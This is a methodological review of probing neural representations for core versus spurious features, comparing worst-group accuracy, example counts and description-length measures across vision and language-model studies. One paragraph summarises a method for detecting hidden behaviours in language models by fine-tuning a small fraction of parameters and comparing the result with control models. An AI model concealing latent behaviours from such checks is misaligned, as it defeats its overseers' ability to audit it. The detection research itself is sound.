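The strength of the penalty changes the number of balanced examples needed, even when the feature is strong. The best penalty depends on the number of examples, so a curve drawn with one fixed penalty partly reflects how well that penalty suits each sample size. Whitney and colleagues acknowledge that their measures depend on the whole probing algorithm, including settings such as the penalty.

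Reducing the number of activations also makes fitting easier, because a head with 64 inputs should need fewer examples than one with 2,048. Ye and colleagues kept only the 64 directions in which the activations varied most and fitted the head to those. With their method, average worst-group accuracy was 93.2% on Waterbirds and 94.2% on CelebA, compared with 93.1% and 94.5% using all the features. However, a faint core feature may lie outside those directions, and then no number of balanced examples would be enough for the head to use it.

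The number of available examples also depends on how "balanced" is defined. Because flipped labels made the usual four groups unreliable, Ye and colleagues balanced only the backgrounds. On the Waterbirds validation data, this allows a set of up to 1,198 images instead of 532. Without flipped labels, they reached 95.0%, compared with Kirichenko and colleagues' 92.9%. The extra images may partly explain the difference, but Ye and colleagues also used a different penalty.

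Small groups make each point on the curve uncertain. At 90% accuracy, the standard error from the test images is about 1.2 points for the smallest Waterbirds group, which has 642 images, and 2.2 points for the 180 blond men in CelebA. When an experimenter chooses the penalty on half of the Waterbirds validation data, the smallest group has about 66 images and the standard error is 3.7 points. Worst-group accuracy is also the minimum of several noisy group accuracies, so it tends to come out too low, which makes the estimated number of balanced examples needed too high.

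Repeated draws help less than independent sets would, because large balanced sets all reuse the same 133 waterbirds on land. Whitney and colleagues prove a guarantee for independent sets. For a tolerance of 0.1 and 95% confidence, it requires about 150 sets, or roughly 80,000 images for a curve that runs to 532 images. In their experiments they resampled from a single data set, as anyone working with Waterbirds would have to.

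### The target decides the ranking

Fixing the target loss ε makes the ranking of representations depend on ε instead of on the number of examples. In the MNIST experiment, the autoencoder would have ranked best of the three representations with a target of 0.8 nats, since only it got below that loss with 60 examples. With a target of 0.1 nats, it ranked worst. Whitney and colleagues treat the target as part of the design specification, which works for an engineer who knows what accuracy the product needs.

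Someone asking whether a network has learned birds has no specified target accuracy. On Waterbirds, both the frozen ImageNet features (88.7%) and the network that also trained on Waterbirds (92.9%) can reach a target of 85%, but only the second reaches 92%. Publishing both curves of accuracy against the number of balanced examples would be more informative than publishing a single count of examples needed.

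### Recovering an ability or teaching it

When fine-tuning improves a language model, researchers face a similar question about whether the training elicited an ability the model already had or taught it a new one. *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors* (Donoway, Joren and colleagues, 2026) argues that accuracy, loss curves and sample complexity do not cleanly distinguish the two cases. A model with a latent ability can look identical to a model without it before fine-tuning, and both can improve with more data.

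They propose excess description length (EDL). It compares the model's loss on each training example, measured before the model trains on that example, with the final model's average loss on new examples:

EDL = Σᵢ (loss on example i before training on it − final test loss)

This resembles SDL, but it uses the loss the model actually achieved instead of a chosen target, so it can be computed from any training run without picking ε. The intended interpretation is that eliciting an ability takes few bits, while teaching one takes many.

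A low EDL is ambiguous on its own, though. EDL is close to zero both when the model could do the task from the start and when the labels are random, because in either case the loss falls little or not at all. One has to look at the final loss to tell these cases apart. SDL separates them because it is infinite for a model that never reaches the target.

Donoway and colleagues use toy models to show two more ways early progress can mislead. A model can improve quickly at first by learning the format of the answers, which has nothing to do with the ability. A single example can also remove many bits of uncertainty about which rule applies. Suppose a learner on Waterbirds could follow only two rules, "go by the bird" and "go by the background". One waterbird on land would be enough to choose between them. The low count would then reflect how few rules the learner was considering, and it would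 not explain where the learner got the rule about birds.

*Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) describes a test that limits the number of trainable parameters instead of the number of examples. The experimenters fine-tune a random fraction p of a model's parameters for 100 steps and, every 10 steps, score how strongly the model shows the behaviour. They divide this by the score from fine-tuning all the parameters, to correct for behaviours that are hard for that model to learn even with full fine-tuning. They then compare the ratio with those of similar-sized control models that they believe lack the behaviour. If the suspect model has a much higher ratio than the controls when p is small, it probably already had the behaviour.

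The same design would work for core features. The control would be a network of the same architecture that had no opportunity to learn about birds, and the comparison would show how many fewer balanced examples the trained network needs to reach the target. As with the language models, the conclusion depends on the assumption that the control lacks the feature. A network pretrained on ImageNet would not qualify, because ImageNet includes images of birds.

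*On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training* (2026) defines elicitation differently. One of its regimes covers behaviour that the base model can already produce reliably and that further training only stabilises. This works for tasks such as following a format, where one can check by sampling the model's answers, but it fits unused core features badly. The ColorMNIST network that scored 0% on its worst group showed no sign of classifying those digits by shape, yet a new head recovered 80.4%. An experimenter who looked only at the network's answers would have classified this as teaching, although most of what the new head needed was already in the representation.

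## Description length, and comparing the core feature with the spurious one

Description length, unlike the number of balanced examples a probe needs, can be measured without choosing a target loss. It is the number of bits needed to send the labels to someone who already has the representations, including the bits needed to learn how the two are related. It also puts the core and spurious features on the same scale, so an experimenter can ask which one is easier for a network to learn.

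### Sending labels to someone who has the representations

*Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (Voita and Titov, 2020) describes the measure as a transmission game. A sender and a receiver both have the representations of n images, but only the sender has the labels. The description length is the number of bits the sender must transmit for the receiver to recover every label.

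Suppose the sender and receiver already have the same trained probe. If the probe gives the correct label a probability of p, an efficient code uses −log₂ p bits for that label. A label takes 0.15 bits if its probability is 90%, and 3.3 bits if it is 10%. The total over all labels is the probe's summed loss. Without a probe, they can use the uniform code, which takes log₂ K bits per label when there are K classes.

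However, the receiver does not start with the trained probe. If the probe came free, a large one could memorise all the labels and the message would cost nothing. Online coding deals with this by having the receiver train the probe too. The two agree in advance on an architecture, a random seed and a training procedure, and then follow these steps:

1. The sender transmits the labels of a small first block with the uniform code.
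2. Both train a probe on those labels. They use the same data and seed, so they get identical probes.
3. The sender encodes the next block of labels using the probe, and the receiver decodes them with the identical copy.
4. Both train a new probe on everything sent so far, and they repeat this until all the labels have arrived.

Nobody sends a real message, since the experimenter only needs the losses. If the blocks end at t₁, t₂, …, t_S = n, and pᵢ is the probe trained on the first tᵢ labels, the code length is

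L = t₁ log₂ K − Σᵢ Σⱼ log₂ pᵢ(yⱼ | hⱼ)

Here i runs from 1 to S − 1, and j runs over the images in the block after tᵢ. The probe's size is not itself counted in the description length, so using a large probe increases the total only if it learns more slowly.

As an example with invented losses, take 80 balanced images and two representations, A and B:

| Labels sent | Probe trained on | A: bits per label | A: total bits | B: bits per label | B: total bits |
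|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–10 | nothing | 1.0 | 10 | 1.0 | 10 |
| 11–20 | 10 labels | 0.8 | 8 | 1.2 | 12 |
| 21–40 | 20 labels | 0.5 | 10 | 0.9 | 18 |
| 41–80 | 40 labels | 0.3 | 12 | 0.3 | 12 |
| All | | | 40 | | 52 |

The uniform code would take 80 bits. A probe trained on 40 labels does equally well on either representation, so its final loss would be the same for both. B's code is 12 bits longer because the probe needed more examples to reach that loss. The code length is roughly the area under the curve of loss against the amount of training data, so it can be long even when mutual information is high.

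Variational coding sends the probe itself. The sender and receiver agree on a prior distribution α over the probe's weights, and training produces a second distribution, β, over the weights. The cost is

L = KL(β ‖ α) + the expected loss on the labels

The first term, a Kullback–Leibler divergence, is the number of bits needed to describe the probe. A weight whose exact value hardly matters can be sent at low precision, which takes fewer bits. Voita and Titov used a prior that encourages the probe to drop hidden units, so the size of the trained probe also indicates how complicated the rule is.

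*Evaluation Framework for Highlight Explanations of Context Utilisation in Language Models* (2025) cautions that the variational cost depends strongly on the prior and on the family of distributions allowed for β. In *The Description Length of Deep Learning Models* (2018), the online code for the MNIST labels was 4.1 kilobits, one sixth the length of the variational code. Voita and Titov found the two codes much closer on ELMo, with the online code 6% to 17% longer, and they suggest that the earlier gap came from the particular variational method. Online coding is also easier to run because it needs only an ordinary probe.

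### Similar accuracies, different code lengths

Voita and Titov repeated Hewitt and Liang's control task, which gives each distinct word a random part-of-speech tag. Their probe had two hidden layers of 1,000 units, and the uniform code for the 950,000 labels would take about 5,100 kilobits. These are the accuracies in percent and the online code lengths in kilobits:

| ELMo layer | Accuracy, real tags | Accuracy, random tags | Code length, real tags | Code length, random tags |
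|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word vectors | 93.7 | 96.3 | 173 | 302 |
| First contextual layer | 97.5 | 91.9 | 96 | 515 |
| Second contextual layer | 97.3 | 89.4 | 115 | 717 |

With the context-free word vectors, the probe was less accurate on the real tags than on the random ones, because a context-free vector doesn't show whether "walk" is a noun or a verb. Yet the random tags took 1.7 times as many bits, because the probe has to memorise each word's random tag separately, whereas real tags follow patterns that carry over from one word to another. On the first contextual layer, the variational probe's two hidden layers shrank to 55 and 35 units for the real tags, but only to 272 and 260 for the random ones.

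On the contextual layers, accuracy already separated the two tasks. Both accuracies on the first contextual layer were above 90%, but the probe's error rate was more than three times as high for random tags (8.1%) as for real ones (2.5%). The word vectors are therefore a better argument for code length, because accuracy and code length rank the two tasks in opposite orders there.

Code length was also less sensitive to the choice of probe. For eight of the ten probe sizes, accuracy on the word vectors was higher for the random tags than for the real ones, but the code was shorter for the real tags at every size. Which of the two contextual layers had higher accuracy depended on the random seed, but the first layer always had the shorter code. The lengths themselves were less stable than these rankings, ranging from 477 to 790 kilobits for random tags on the first contextual layer.

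In another experiment, Voita and Titov kept ELMo's word vectors and replaced all the weights above them with random ones. These are the results for the first contextual layer, again in percent and kilobits:

| Property | Accuracy, trained | Accuracy, random | Code length, word vectors | Code length, trained | Code length, random |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Part of speech | 97.8 | 95.7 | 462 | 192 | 294 |
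| Grammatical relation | 94.0 | 90.3 | 175 | 74 | 106 |
| Entity type | 95.0 | 93.5 | 40 | 27 | 35 |
| Semantic role | 91.9 | 84.4 | 381 | 212 | 365 |

For part of speech, the trained layer shortened the code by 270 kilobits compared with the word vectors, and the random layer shortened it by 168, or 62% as much. For semantic roles (who did what to whom), the random layer saved only 9% as much as the trained layer. Code length, like accuracy, therefore needs an untrained baseline.

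*Preliminary Insights in Chronos Frequency Data Understanding and Reconstruction* (2026) applies these checks to a network that forecasts time series, using online coding. It requires the code to be shorter than the uniform code on the real task but no shorter on a control task. Voita and Titov's probe would fail this demanding standard, since its code for random tags on the first contextual layer was about a tenth as long as the uniform code.

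### The ratio of two costs

A network can learn a core feature easily and still rely on a spurious one that is easier. Lovering, Jha and colleagues (2021), in *Predicting Inductive Biases of Pre-Trained Models*, therefore measured both costs and took their ratio:

relative description length = L_spurious / L_core

A value above 1 means that the core feature has the shorter description length. To measure the description length of the spurious feature, they trained a classifier to separate examples that have only that feature from examples that have neither. For the core feature, they trained a classifier to separate examples that have both features from examples that have only the spurious one. All of these examples have the spurious feature, so it can't help the classifier separate them.

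They trained the whole network at each step instead of a probe on frozen activations. Their description lengths therefore measure how easily fine-tuning can pick up a feature from the pretrained weights. The same feature might be much harder to extract by training a new head on the frozen network.

They tested the ratio on 20 pairs of features in computer-generated English sentences, which models had to classify as grammatical or ungrammatical. In some pairs, the core feature was whether the verb agrees with its subject. When the spurious feature was whether the sentence opens with certain words, the description length for BERT was 12 bits for the spurious feature and 150 for the core one, a ratio of 0.08. When the spurious feature was whether the verb agrees with the nearest noun, the description length was 305 bits for the spurious feature and 113 for the core one, a ratio of 2.7.

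Lovering and colleagues then fine-tuned each model on sentences with both features or neither, plus a share of counterexamples with only the spurious feature. This share varied from 0% to 50%. The table shows how well each measure predicted the model's F-score, a combination of precision and recall, averaged over all the shares and kinds of test sentence. The values are rank correlations across the pairs:

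| Model | Core cost alone | Spurious cost alone | Ratio | Difference in costs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | −0.72 | 0.65 | 0.79 | 0.96 |
| RoBERTa | −0.26 | 0.80 | 0.83 | 0.81 |
| GPT-2 | −0.56 | 0.55 | 0.73 | 0.78 |
| T5 | −0.91 | 0.04 | 0.57 | 0.73 |
| LSTM with GloVe word vectors | 0.12 | 0.44 | 0.14 | 0.10 |

The ratio was a good predictor for the four pretrained language models. When the core feature had the shorter description length, the models tended to use it even without any counterexamples. The accuracy of the same classifiers was not predictive, because they could learn almost all the features to high accuracy.

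Other measures sometimes predicted behaviour better than the ratio. For T5, the description length of the core feature alone was a better predictor, and for three of the four pretrained models, subtracting the description lengths worked better than dividing them. The LSTM, an older type of network, learned the task for only 11 of the 20 pairs, and most of those required 50% counterexamples, which left little variation to predict. The 20 pairs also came from only three grammatical rules. Lovering and colleagues note that they have not shown the relation to be causal, which would require changing the description length of a feature before fine-tuning and seeing whether the model's reliance on that feature changes.

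### The same ratio under reinforcement learning

Cruz, Pona and colleagues (2023), in *Reinforcement Learning Fine-tuning of Language Models is Biased Towards More Extractable Features*, asked whether the ratio also predicts what a model learns from rewards. They trained GPT-2 to continue film reviews with positive text if the prompt had the core feature and with negative text if it did not. A second network scored the sentiment and supplied the reward. These were the six pairs of features, with costs in bits:

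| Core feature | Spurious feature | Spurious cost | Core cost | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Even number of spaces near the start | Opening dash | 171 | 907 | 0.19 |
| High rating out of 10 | The word "review" | 117 | 207 | 0.57 |
| "Film" instead of "movie" | Opening "A" | 113 | 174 | 0.65 |
| Dollar sign, placed second | Hash sign | 169 | 127 | 1.33 |
| Dollar sign, placed first | Hash sign | 169 | 107 | 1.58 |
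| Opening dash | Even number of spaces near the start | 897 | 159 | 5.64 |

With no counterexamples in training, the reward on prompts that had exactly one of the two features tended to rise with the ratio. At a ratio of 5.64, GPT-2 relied on the core feature from the start. At lower ratios, it needed counterexamples before it earned a high reward on prompts with only the spurious feature. The counterexamples had to make up 1% of the training prompts at a ratio of 0.65, 5% at 0.57 and 50% at 0.19.

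The last of these figures doesn't show that GPT-2 learned to count spaces. Negative text is the correct response to a prompt with only the spurious feature, and the reward on prompts with both features fell sharply at the same time. Cruz and colleagues suggest that the model had learned to write negative text whatever the prompt.

The range from 0.19 to 5.64 is less varied than it looks, because its two ends are the same pair of features with their roles swapped. The ratio of 5.64 is so high mainly because the spurious feature, the number of spaces, has a long description length. Cruz and colleagues chose that feature because GPT-2 could barely detect it. The core feature's description length was 159 bits, more than the 107 bits in the pair with a ratio of 1.58. A high ratio therefore predicts which feature the model will prefer, but it doesn't show that the core feature is especially easy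 to learn.

### More data can change the preferred feature

Neither cost says how much a feature helps with the task. Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, add this by treating training as compression. In their account, published in March 2026, a network trained on N examples behaves as if it chose the feature f with the lowest total cost:

total cost = L(f) + N · loss(f)

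L(f) is the one-off cost of describing a predictor that uses the feature, and loss(f) is the average number of bits each label still costs with that predictor. If the spurious feature is simpler and the core feature predicts better, the preference switches at

N = (L_core − L_spurious) / (loss_spurious − loss_core)

Suppose that a rule based on a digit's shape takes 1,000 more bits to describe than one based on its colour, and that shape determines the label. If colour matches the label in 75% of images, the colour rule needs another 0.81 bits per image to specify the labels, so the shape rule gives the shorter total description after about 1,230 images. If colour matches in 95%, the figures are 0.29 bits and about 3,490 images.

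By a similar calculation, a network that already uses the background in Waterbirds gains little from learning to recognise the birds. The background leaves 0.24 bits of uncertainty about each of the 4,795 training labels, or about 1,170 bits in total. On this account, the network will learn to recognise the birds only if describing how to do so takes fewer than 1,170 bits. Pretraining shortens that description by supplying useful features in advance, which would fit the advantage that Kirichenko and colleagues found for pretrained networks.

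Marty and colleagues tested the account on coloured handwritten digits. For each feature, they made a version of the data in which only that feature predicted the label, trained networks on it, and estimated L(f) from the online code. They then trained other networks on the original data at many sizes and recorded when they switched from relying on one feature to relying on the other. Across their configurations, the predicted and observed switch points had a correlation of 0.976.

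In one experiment, increasing the amount of training data eventually reduced the network's reliance on the core feature, the digit's shape, which predicted the label 85% of the time. The colour did not predict the label on its own, but it determined the label when combined with a watermark at the edge of the image. To use the watermark, a network had to memorise 100 random patterns. Reliance on shape peaked at intermediate data sizes and then fell as memorising the patterns became worthwhile. A network may therefore fail to use the core feature because it was trained on too few examples or too many.

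The experiments used small networks and simple images, and each candidate predictor used a separate set of features. Real networks also mixed the features near the switch point, where the theory predicts a sudden change.

*Sometimes less is more* (Paren, October 2026) partly supports the compression account. Each feature was a parity, meaning whether a hidden subset of bits contains an odd number of 1s. One feature had 8 bits and matched the label 85% of the time. The other had 6 to 12 bits, and Paren varied how often it matched the label. With at least 80,000 examples, both a multilayer perceptron and a transformer used the more reliable feature, as the compression account would predict.

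But that transformer also got more training steps when it had more data. With the number of steps fixed at 10,000, a transformer trying to learn an 18-bit parity was 75.7% accurate on new examples after training on 8,000 examples, and 50.1% after training on 80,000, which it could not even fit. When the number of steps grew with the data, it reached 100% with 80,000 examples. The compression account describes which feature is worth learning, but a network can run out of training time before learning it.

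### How code lengths can mislead

The same problem can affect the online code, because the probe trains on larger and larger sets. If the number of training steps is fixed, the probe's loss on the last blocks may reflect incomplete training instead of the representation. *Sequential Learning Of Neural Networks for Prequential MDL* (2022) compares ways of training between blocks and reports much shorter codes than earlier work on several standard data sets. Starting each probe from the previous one's weights saves time but sometimes made the results worse.

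Code length and the ratio also depend on the number of labels. Suppose that learning either the bird or the background takes 100 bits, that mislabelled birds add 0.2 bits per image, and that the background labels are perfect. With 500 images, the bird labels take 200 bits and the background labels take 100, a ratio of 0.5. With 5,000 images, the bird labels take 1,100 bits and the background labels still take 100, so the ratio falls to 0.09 even though the bird is no harder to learn.

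The code length also depends on the block schedule. If the sender in the earlier example had transmitted the first 40 labels with the uniform code, representation A would have taken 52 bits instead of 40. Voita and Titov's first block was 0.1% of the data, which is less than one image in a balanced Waterbirds set of 532. Their last block was half of the data, so a single probe encoded half the labels. Two code lengths are comparable only if they were computed with the same schedule and number of examples.

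The type of network and the inputs can change the ratio by orders of magnitude. Lovering et al. and Cruz et al. both used an artificial task in which the core feature is that the first and last numbers of a sequence are equal and the spurious feature is that the sequence contains a 2. The ratio was about 0.001 for an LSTM with a vocabulary of 50,000 numbers, and 0.29 for a transformer with a vocabulary of ten digits. This core feature still ranked as the hardest of the four tested in each study.

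In that LSTM experiment, the core feature had a description length of 398 kilobits, about twice that of the uniform code for 200,000 labels. Lovering and colleagues found that codes longer than the uniform code came from overfitting on the small early blocks, where the classifier made confident mistakes, so the long code doesn't show that the network was unable to learn the feature.

A high total can therefore mean that the feature is absent or that the probe is slow to find it. With the blocks from the earlier example, a probe that always guesses uses 80 bits. A probe that uses 1, 2.4, 1.8 and 0.25 bits per label in the four blocks also uses 80 bits in total, but by the end it has clearly found the feature. The loss on the last block distinguishes the two probes, though a loss no better than guessing still wouldn't prove that the feature is missing.

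## The criteria applied to five small representations

The following example shows how the tests differ and is simple enough to work out every score exactly. The input consists of a spurious bit s and 32 other bits, x₁ to x₃₂. The core feature is c = x₁ XOR x₂, which is 1 if x₁ and x₂ differ and 0 if they match. In the training data, s usually equals c. In the probing data, all 33 bits are independent and equally likely to be 0 or 1, so the four combinations of c and s are equally common and s carries no information about c.

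Suppose that five networks have these representations:

- **A:** s and c
- **B:** s, x₁ and x₂
- **C:** s and a copy of c that is wrong 10% of the time, at random
- **D:** s and x₁
- **E:** the raw input, all 33 bits

| | Best linear accuracy | Worst group, linear | Best nonlinear accuracy | Mutual information | Linear usable information | Examples needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100% | 100% | 100% | 1 bit | 1 bit | 10–12 |
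| B | 75% | 50% | 100% | 1 bit | 0 bits | 11–13 |
| C | 90% | 90% | 90% | 0.531 bits | 0.531 bits | never perfect |
| D | 50% | 50% | 50% | 0 bits | 0 bits | never |
| E | 75% | 50% | 100% | 1 bit | 0 bits | 20–43 |

The last column shows how many random examples are needed for at least a 99.9% chance that only the correct rule still fits. The lower figure is for a probe limited to rules with the right number of inputs (one for A, two for B and E), and the higher figure is for a probe that allows any number.

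### Where the entries come from

A contains c itself, so a linear probe only has to put its weight on c. In C, the copy is right 90% of the time and s doesn't help, so the remaining uncertainty about c is the entropy of a 90/10 split, 0.469 bits. C therefore carries 0.531 bits of information about c, and a linear probe can use all of it by predicting the copy's value with 90% confidence.

In D, x₂ is equally likely to match x₁ or differ from it, so x₁ alone reveals nothing about c.

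In B, the rule "predict 1 if x₁ + x₂ is more than 0.5" is right for three of the four combinations of x₁ and x₂ and wrong when both are 1. No straight line separates all four correctly, so 75% is the highest accuracy a linear rule can reach. All the errors are on examples with c = 0, half of which the rule misclassifies.

No other linear rule does better on its worst group. If each bit is written as +1 or −1, flipping every bit leaves c unchanged but reverses the sign of any weighted sum. For each value of c, the sum is therefore positive as often as it is negative. An offset shifts the sums for both values in the same direction, so the rule is right at most half the time for one value of c. The same argument applies to E.

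The rule with 75% accuracy extracts zero usable information because its one wrong answer is also its most confident. Let f be the probe's score for c = 1, and let the margin be f when c is 1 and −f when c is 0, so that a positive margin means a correct answer. With the bits written as ±1, the rule is f = x₁ + x₂ + 1, and its margins on the four combinations are 1, 1, 1 and −3. Used as a logistic regression, it has an average loss of 1.44 bits, which is worse than the 1 bit for guessing.

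Rescaling the weights doesn't help. Since c is uncorrelated with each individual input, the average margin of any linear rule is zero. The loss is a convex function of the margin, so its average can't be lower than its value at a margin of zero, which is 1 bit. So with enough data, logistic regression would set all the weights close to zero instead of finding the 75% rule.

Average accuracy can thus make B and E look like partial successes. *What's up with LLMs representing XORs of arbitrary features?* is an online discussion of why linear probes on language models often recover XORs of unrelated properties. One participant points out that a probe can reach about 75% accuracy on an XOR by computing only whether at least one of the two properties is present. Another tried to replicate the effect on a different model and got over 90% for each property but at most 75% for their XOR, which is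 weak evidence that the model had computed the XOR. Worst-group accuracy or loss would have been more informative.

B's network discarded 30 irrelevant bits and E's left its input unchanged, but their entries differ only in the last column, the number of examples needed.

### The count depends on the probe

Suppose the probe looks for a set of inputs whose XOR equals c. On a random example, any wrong set gives the right answer half the time, so it fits all of n examples with probability 2⁻ⁿ. With K candidate sets, the chance that any wrong one still fits is less than K / 2ⁿ. This falls below 0.1% when

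n ≥ log₂ K + 10

E has 2³³ sets of inputs, so a probe that allows any set needs 43 examples. *Toward Attribute Efficient Learning Algorithms* describes the standard algorithm, which treats each example as a linear equation modulo 2 and solves the equations by Gaussian elimination, so the probe doesn't have to try every set. With exactly 33 examples, the equations have a single solution only 28.9% of the time, a figure that *Achieving the Capacity of a DNA Storage Channel with Linear Coding Schemes* (2021) derives for large random square systems. Ten more examples raise this to over 99.9%.

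A probe that considers only pairs has far fewer candidates. The 32 x bits form 496 pairs, and ruling out the 495 wrong ones takes 19 examples. Including pairs that contain s raises the number of candidates to 528 and the number of examples to 20. The representation and the target are the same as before, but the probe needs less than half as many examples because the assumption that the answer is a pair is built into it.

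Other probes need many more examples. A full quadratic probe has 562 weights on E, so ordinary least squares needs at least 562 examples to determine them all. For neural-network probes, theory gives growth rates instead of exact counts. *SGD Finds then Tunes Features in Two-Layer Neural Networks* (2023) proves that a two-layer network can learn a two-bit XOR among d bits from a number of examples proportional to d, up to logarithmic factors. Kernel methods, which learn only how to weight a fixed set of features, need a number that grows at least as fast as d². According to *Sharper Guarantees for Learning Neural Network Classifiers with Gradient Methods* (2024), a neural network also needs about d² examples when its training steps are so small that it behaves like a kernel method.

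Wrong labels affect the probes differently too. If 1% of labels are wrong, a set of 43 examples has only a 65% chance of being error-free, and a single error can ruin the result of Gaussian elimination. *Hidden Progress in Deep Learning* (2022) notes that learning such rules from noisy labels is believed to be computationally hard in general. But there are only 496 pairs here, so the probe can check them all and choose the one that agrees with most of the labels.

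A count is therefore useful mainly when compared with another count from the same probe. The probe limited to pairs needs 11 examples for B and 20 for E, while the one that allows any set needs 13 and 43. Both results show that B's network made c easier to learn, but how much easier depends on the probe.

### More data can reverse the ranking

Whitney and colleagues use a similar example to show that the better of two representations can depend on the number of examples. The label is the XOR of an unknown set of d input bits. One representation is a noisy copy of the label, and following it gives the same accuracy at every sample size. The other is the raw input, which is nearly useless with far fewer than d examples but gives almost perfect accuracy with somewhat more than d.

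C and E are a small version of this. Suppose that the probe on C simply follows the copy, and that the probe on E picks at random among the candidates that fit every example so far. A wrong candidate is right on half of new inputs. These are approximate accuracies:

| | C | E, any set of inputs | E, pairs only |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 examples | 90% | 50% | 89% |
| 11 examples | 90% | 50% | 94% |
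| 34 examples | 90% | 89% | 100% |
| 35 examples | 90% | 94% | 100% |

E overtakes C at 11 examples with one probe and at 35 with the other.

Description length switches from C to E later than accuracy does. Each label takes 0.469 bits with C, however many there are. With E, an ideal code that starts by treating all candidates as equally likely needs 33 bits in total if any set is allowed, so C has the shorter code for up to 70 labels. If only pairs are allowed, E needs about 9 bits, and C has the shorter code for up to 19 labels. When any set is allowed, accuracy favours E and description length favours C between 35 and 70 labels.

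An engineer with plenty of labels should prefer E, since it can support a perfect classifier and C can't. But C's network learned something close to the core feature, while E's learned nothing. Measuring learning requires comparing each representation with the raw input at the same number of examples, because with enough data the raw input eventually looks as good as A.

### An order of testing

The differences between these tests suggest an order for running them, starting with the one that can settle the question without a probe.

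**1. Does the network use the feature?** In this example, flipping x₁ reverses c and leaves s unchanged. If the predictions change to match the new value of c, the network has and uses the core feature. The direction of the change matters because, if D's head followed x₁, its prediction would change with every flip but match c only half the time.

**2. Linear probe on balanced data.** Reporting worst-group accuracy and loss alongside average accuracy helps the experimenter avoid mistaking the 75% accuracy on B and E for partial success. A successful probe also provides a direction for editing the representation, which allows a second test of whether the network uses the feature.

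That second test can fail because of the probe. Emneby, Yocum and Allen (2026), in *Pretty Linear Liars*, fitted linear probes for a person's birth year to the activations of the language model Llama-2-7B. They then replaced one person's activation along the probe's direction with another's, and measured how far the model's predicted decade was from the second person's. Errors are mean squared errors, with birth year in standardised units:

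| Direction from | Error in reading birth year | Error in predicted decade after the edit |
|---|---|---|
| Probe without a penalty | 0.067 | 13.7 |
| Probe with a penalty on large weights | 0.251 | 7.1 |
| Training directly on the effect of edits | 0.689 | 6.4 |

With no edit, the error is 13.7. The probe that best fitted birth year found a direction that had almost no effect on the model's output.

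Emneby and colleagues explain this with the weight that a probe gives to each principal component of the activations:

weight = covariance with the target / (variance + λ/n)

where λ is the strength of the penalty and n is the number of examples. Without a penalty, a component that hardly varies can get a very large weight from a slight chance covariance. They fitted and scored the probes on the same 8,000 prompts, with 4,096 activations each, so some of the unpenalised probe's advantage in reading birth year was probably overfitting. But they found the same pattern in a small transformer where the data covered every possible sequence of up to eight symbols, so sampling noise can't be the whole explanation. They recommend choosing the penalty that makes edits most effective. If an edit along an unpenalised probe's direction has no effect, that is weak evidence that the network doesn't use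 the feature.

**3. Comparison with baselines.** The same probe is also run on baselines, which include an untrained copy of the network, the network before this training run, and simple descriptions of the input. Garg used such descriptions to reassess several published probes. For the Othello network, a predictor that used only which player had placed each disc, and ignored every later flip, was 80% accurate. The linear probe for black and white discs scored only 74%, so it gave no evidence that the network tracks flips. The linear probe that labelled discs relative to the current player scored 99%, compared with 81% for the equivalent simple predictor. Garg also examined probes that predicted users' attributes, such as age and gender, from a language model with 94% to 98% accuracy. A classifier that used only short sequences of words or characters from the conversations scored 92% to 98%.

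A probe can also beat these baselines when the feature is a by-product of other computations. *Compressed Computation* (2025) describes a small network for computing ANDs of its inputs, in which XORs were linearly readable too. This is possible because

x₁ XOR x₂ = x₁ + x₂ − 2(x₁ AND x₂)

The XOR needed larger probe weights than a single input did (up to 13.3 compared with 4), so a probe with a strong penalty could miss it. A network trained on a related task that doesn't need the XOR would be a suitable control.

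**4. If the linear probe fails, a nonlinear one is worth trying.** Its success can mean that the linear probe had an unsuitable target, as happened with the Othello network. Linear probes for disc colour did badly, so *Emergent World Representations* (2022) concluded that any representation of the board did not have a simple linear form. Nonlinear probes reached 98.7% accuracy. Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, then traced the gap to the choice of target, since linear probes could read whether each disc belonged to the current player.

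They also tested whether the network uses the probe's directions, by adding them to the activations to switch a disc's owner. They then compared the network's predicted moves with the legal moves on the edited board. The average number of errors fell from 2.72 without the edit to 0.10 with it, slightly better than the 0.12 from an earlier method that used nonlinear probes. A gap between linear and nonlinear scores can therefore mean that the experimenter is probing for the wrong variable. Restating the target wouldn't help with B in the same way, because a linear probe can read x₁ and x₂ separately but the task depends on their XOR.

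The fifth step is to plot accuracy against the number of examples for both the trained network and the baselines, using the same probe. This step takes the most resources, but in the five-representation example it is the only one that distinguishes B from E.

### What the disagreements mean

If the linear probe clearly beats its baselines but the predictions don't change with the core feature, the network represents the feature but doesn't use it, and a new head should fix the classifier. This would happen if A's head used only s.

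The opposite result, where the predictions follow the core feature but a linear probe on the last layer fails, points to a mistake in the experiment, because the original head is also a linear rule on that layer. If the network is 90% accurate on its worst group, a linear probe that scores only 60% on the same data has too strong a penalty, too few examples or some other fault.

In C, linear and nonlinear probes level off at the same score, and more data doesn't help. The network may have a degraded copy of the core feature, but the scores would be the same if the representation were perfect and 10% of the labels were wrong, or if the probe were reading some unlabelled property that agrees with the core feature 90% of the time. Running the same probe on a network trained without the shortcut helps test whether wrong labels are the cause, because they should limit that network's score too.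 It doesn't rule out the unlabelled property, because both networks might represent it.

When only the nonlinear probe succeeds, the representation could be like B or like E. If the probe needs as many examples as a probe on the raw input, there is no evidence that training made the core feature easier to recover. If it needs fewer, training has probably removed irrelevant information or made x₁ and x₂ easier to read. The network may not have combined x₁ and x₂, so whether it has "learned" the core feature depends on whether learning requires combining them.

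The results are hardest to interpret when every probe fails. D has no information about c and E has all of it, yet with 20 examples, a probe that allows any set of inputs does no better than guessing on D and only slightly better on E. With 43 examples, it would succeed on E, but in a real network nobody knows how many examples would be enough. Testing for the ingredients of c separately could also mislead, because x₁ can be read perfectly from D.

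Even a correct finding that a network lacks the core feature applies only to that point in its training. Qiu and colleagues trained networks on an unlimited supply of new examples, and the networks eventually fitted the core feature perfectly, even when the spurious feature matched it 99% of the time.
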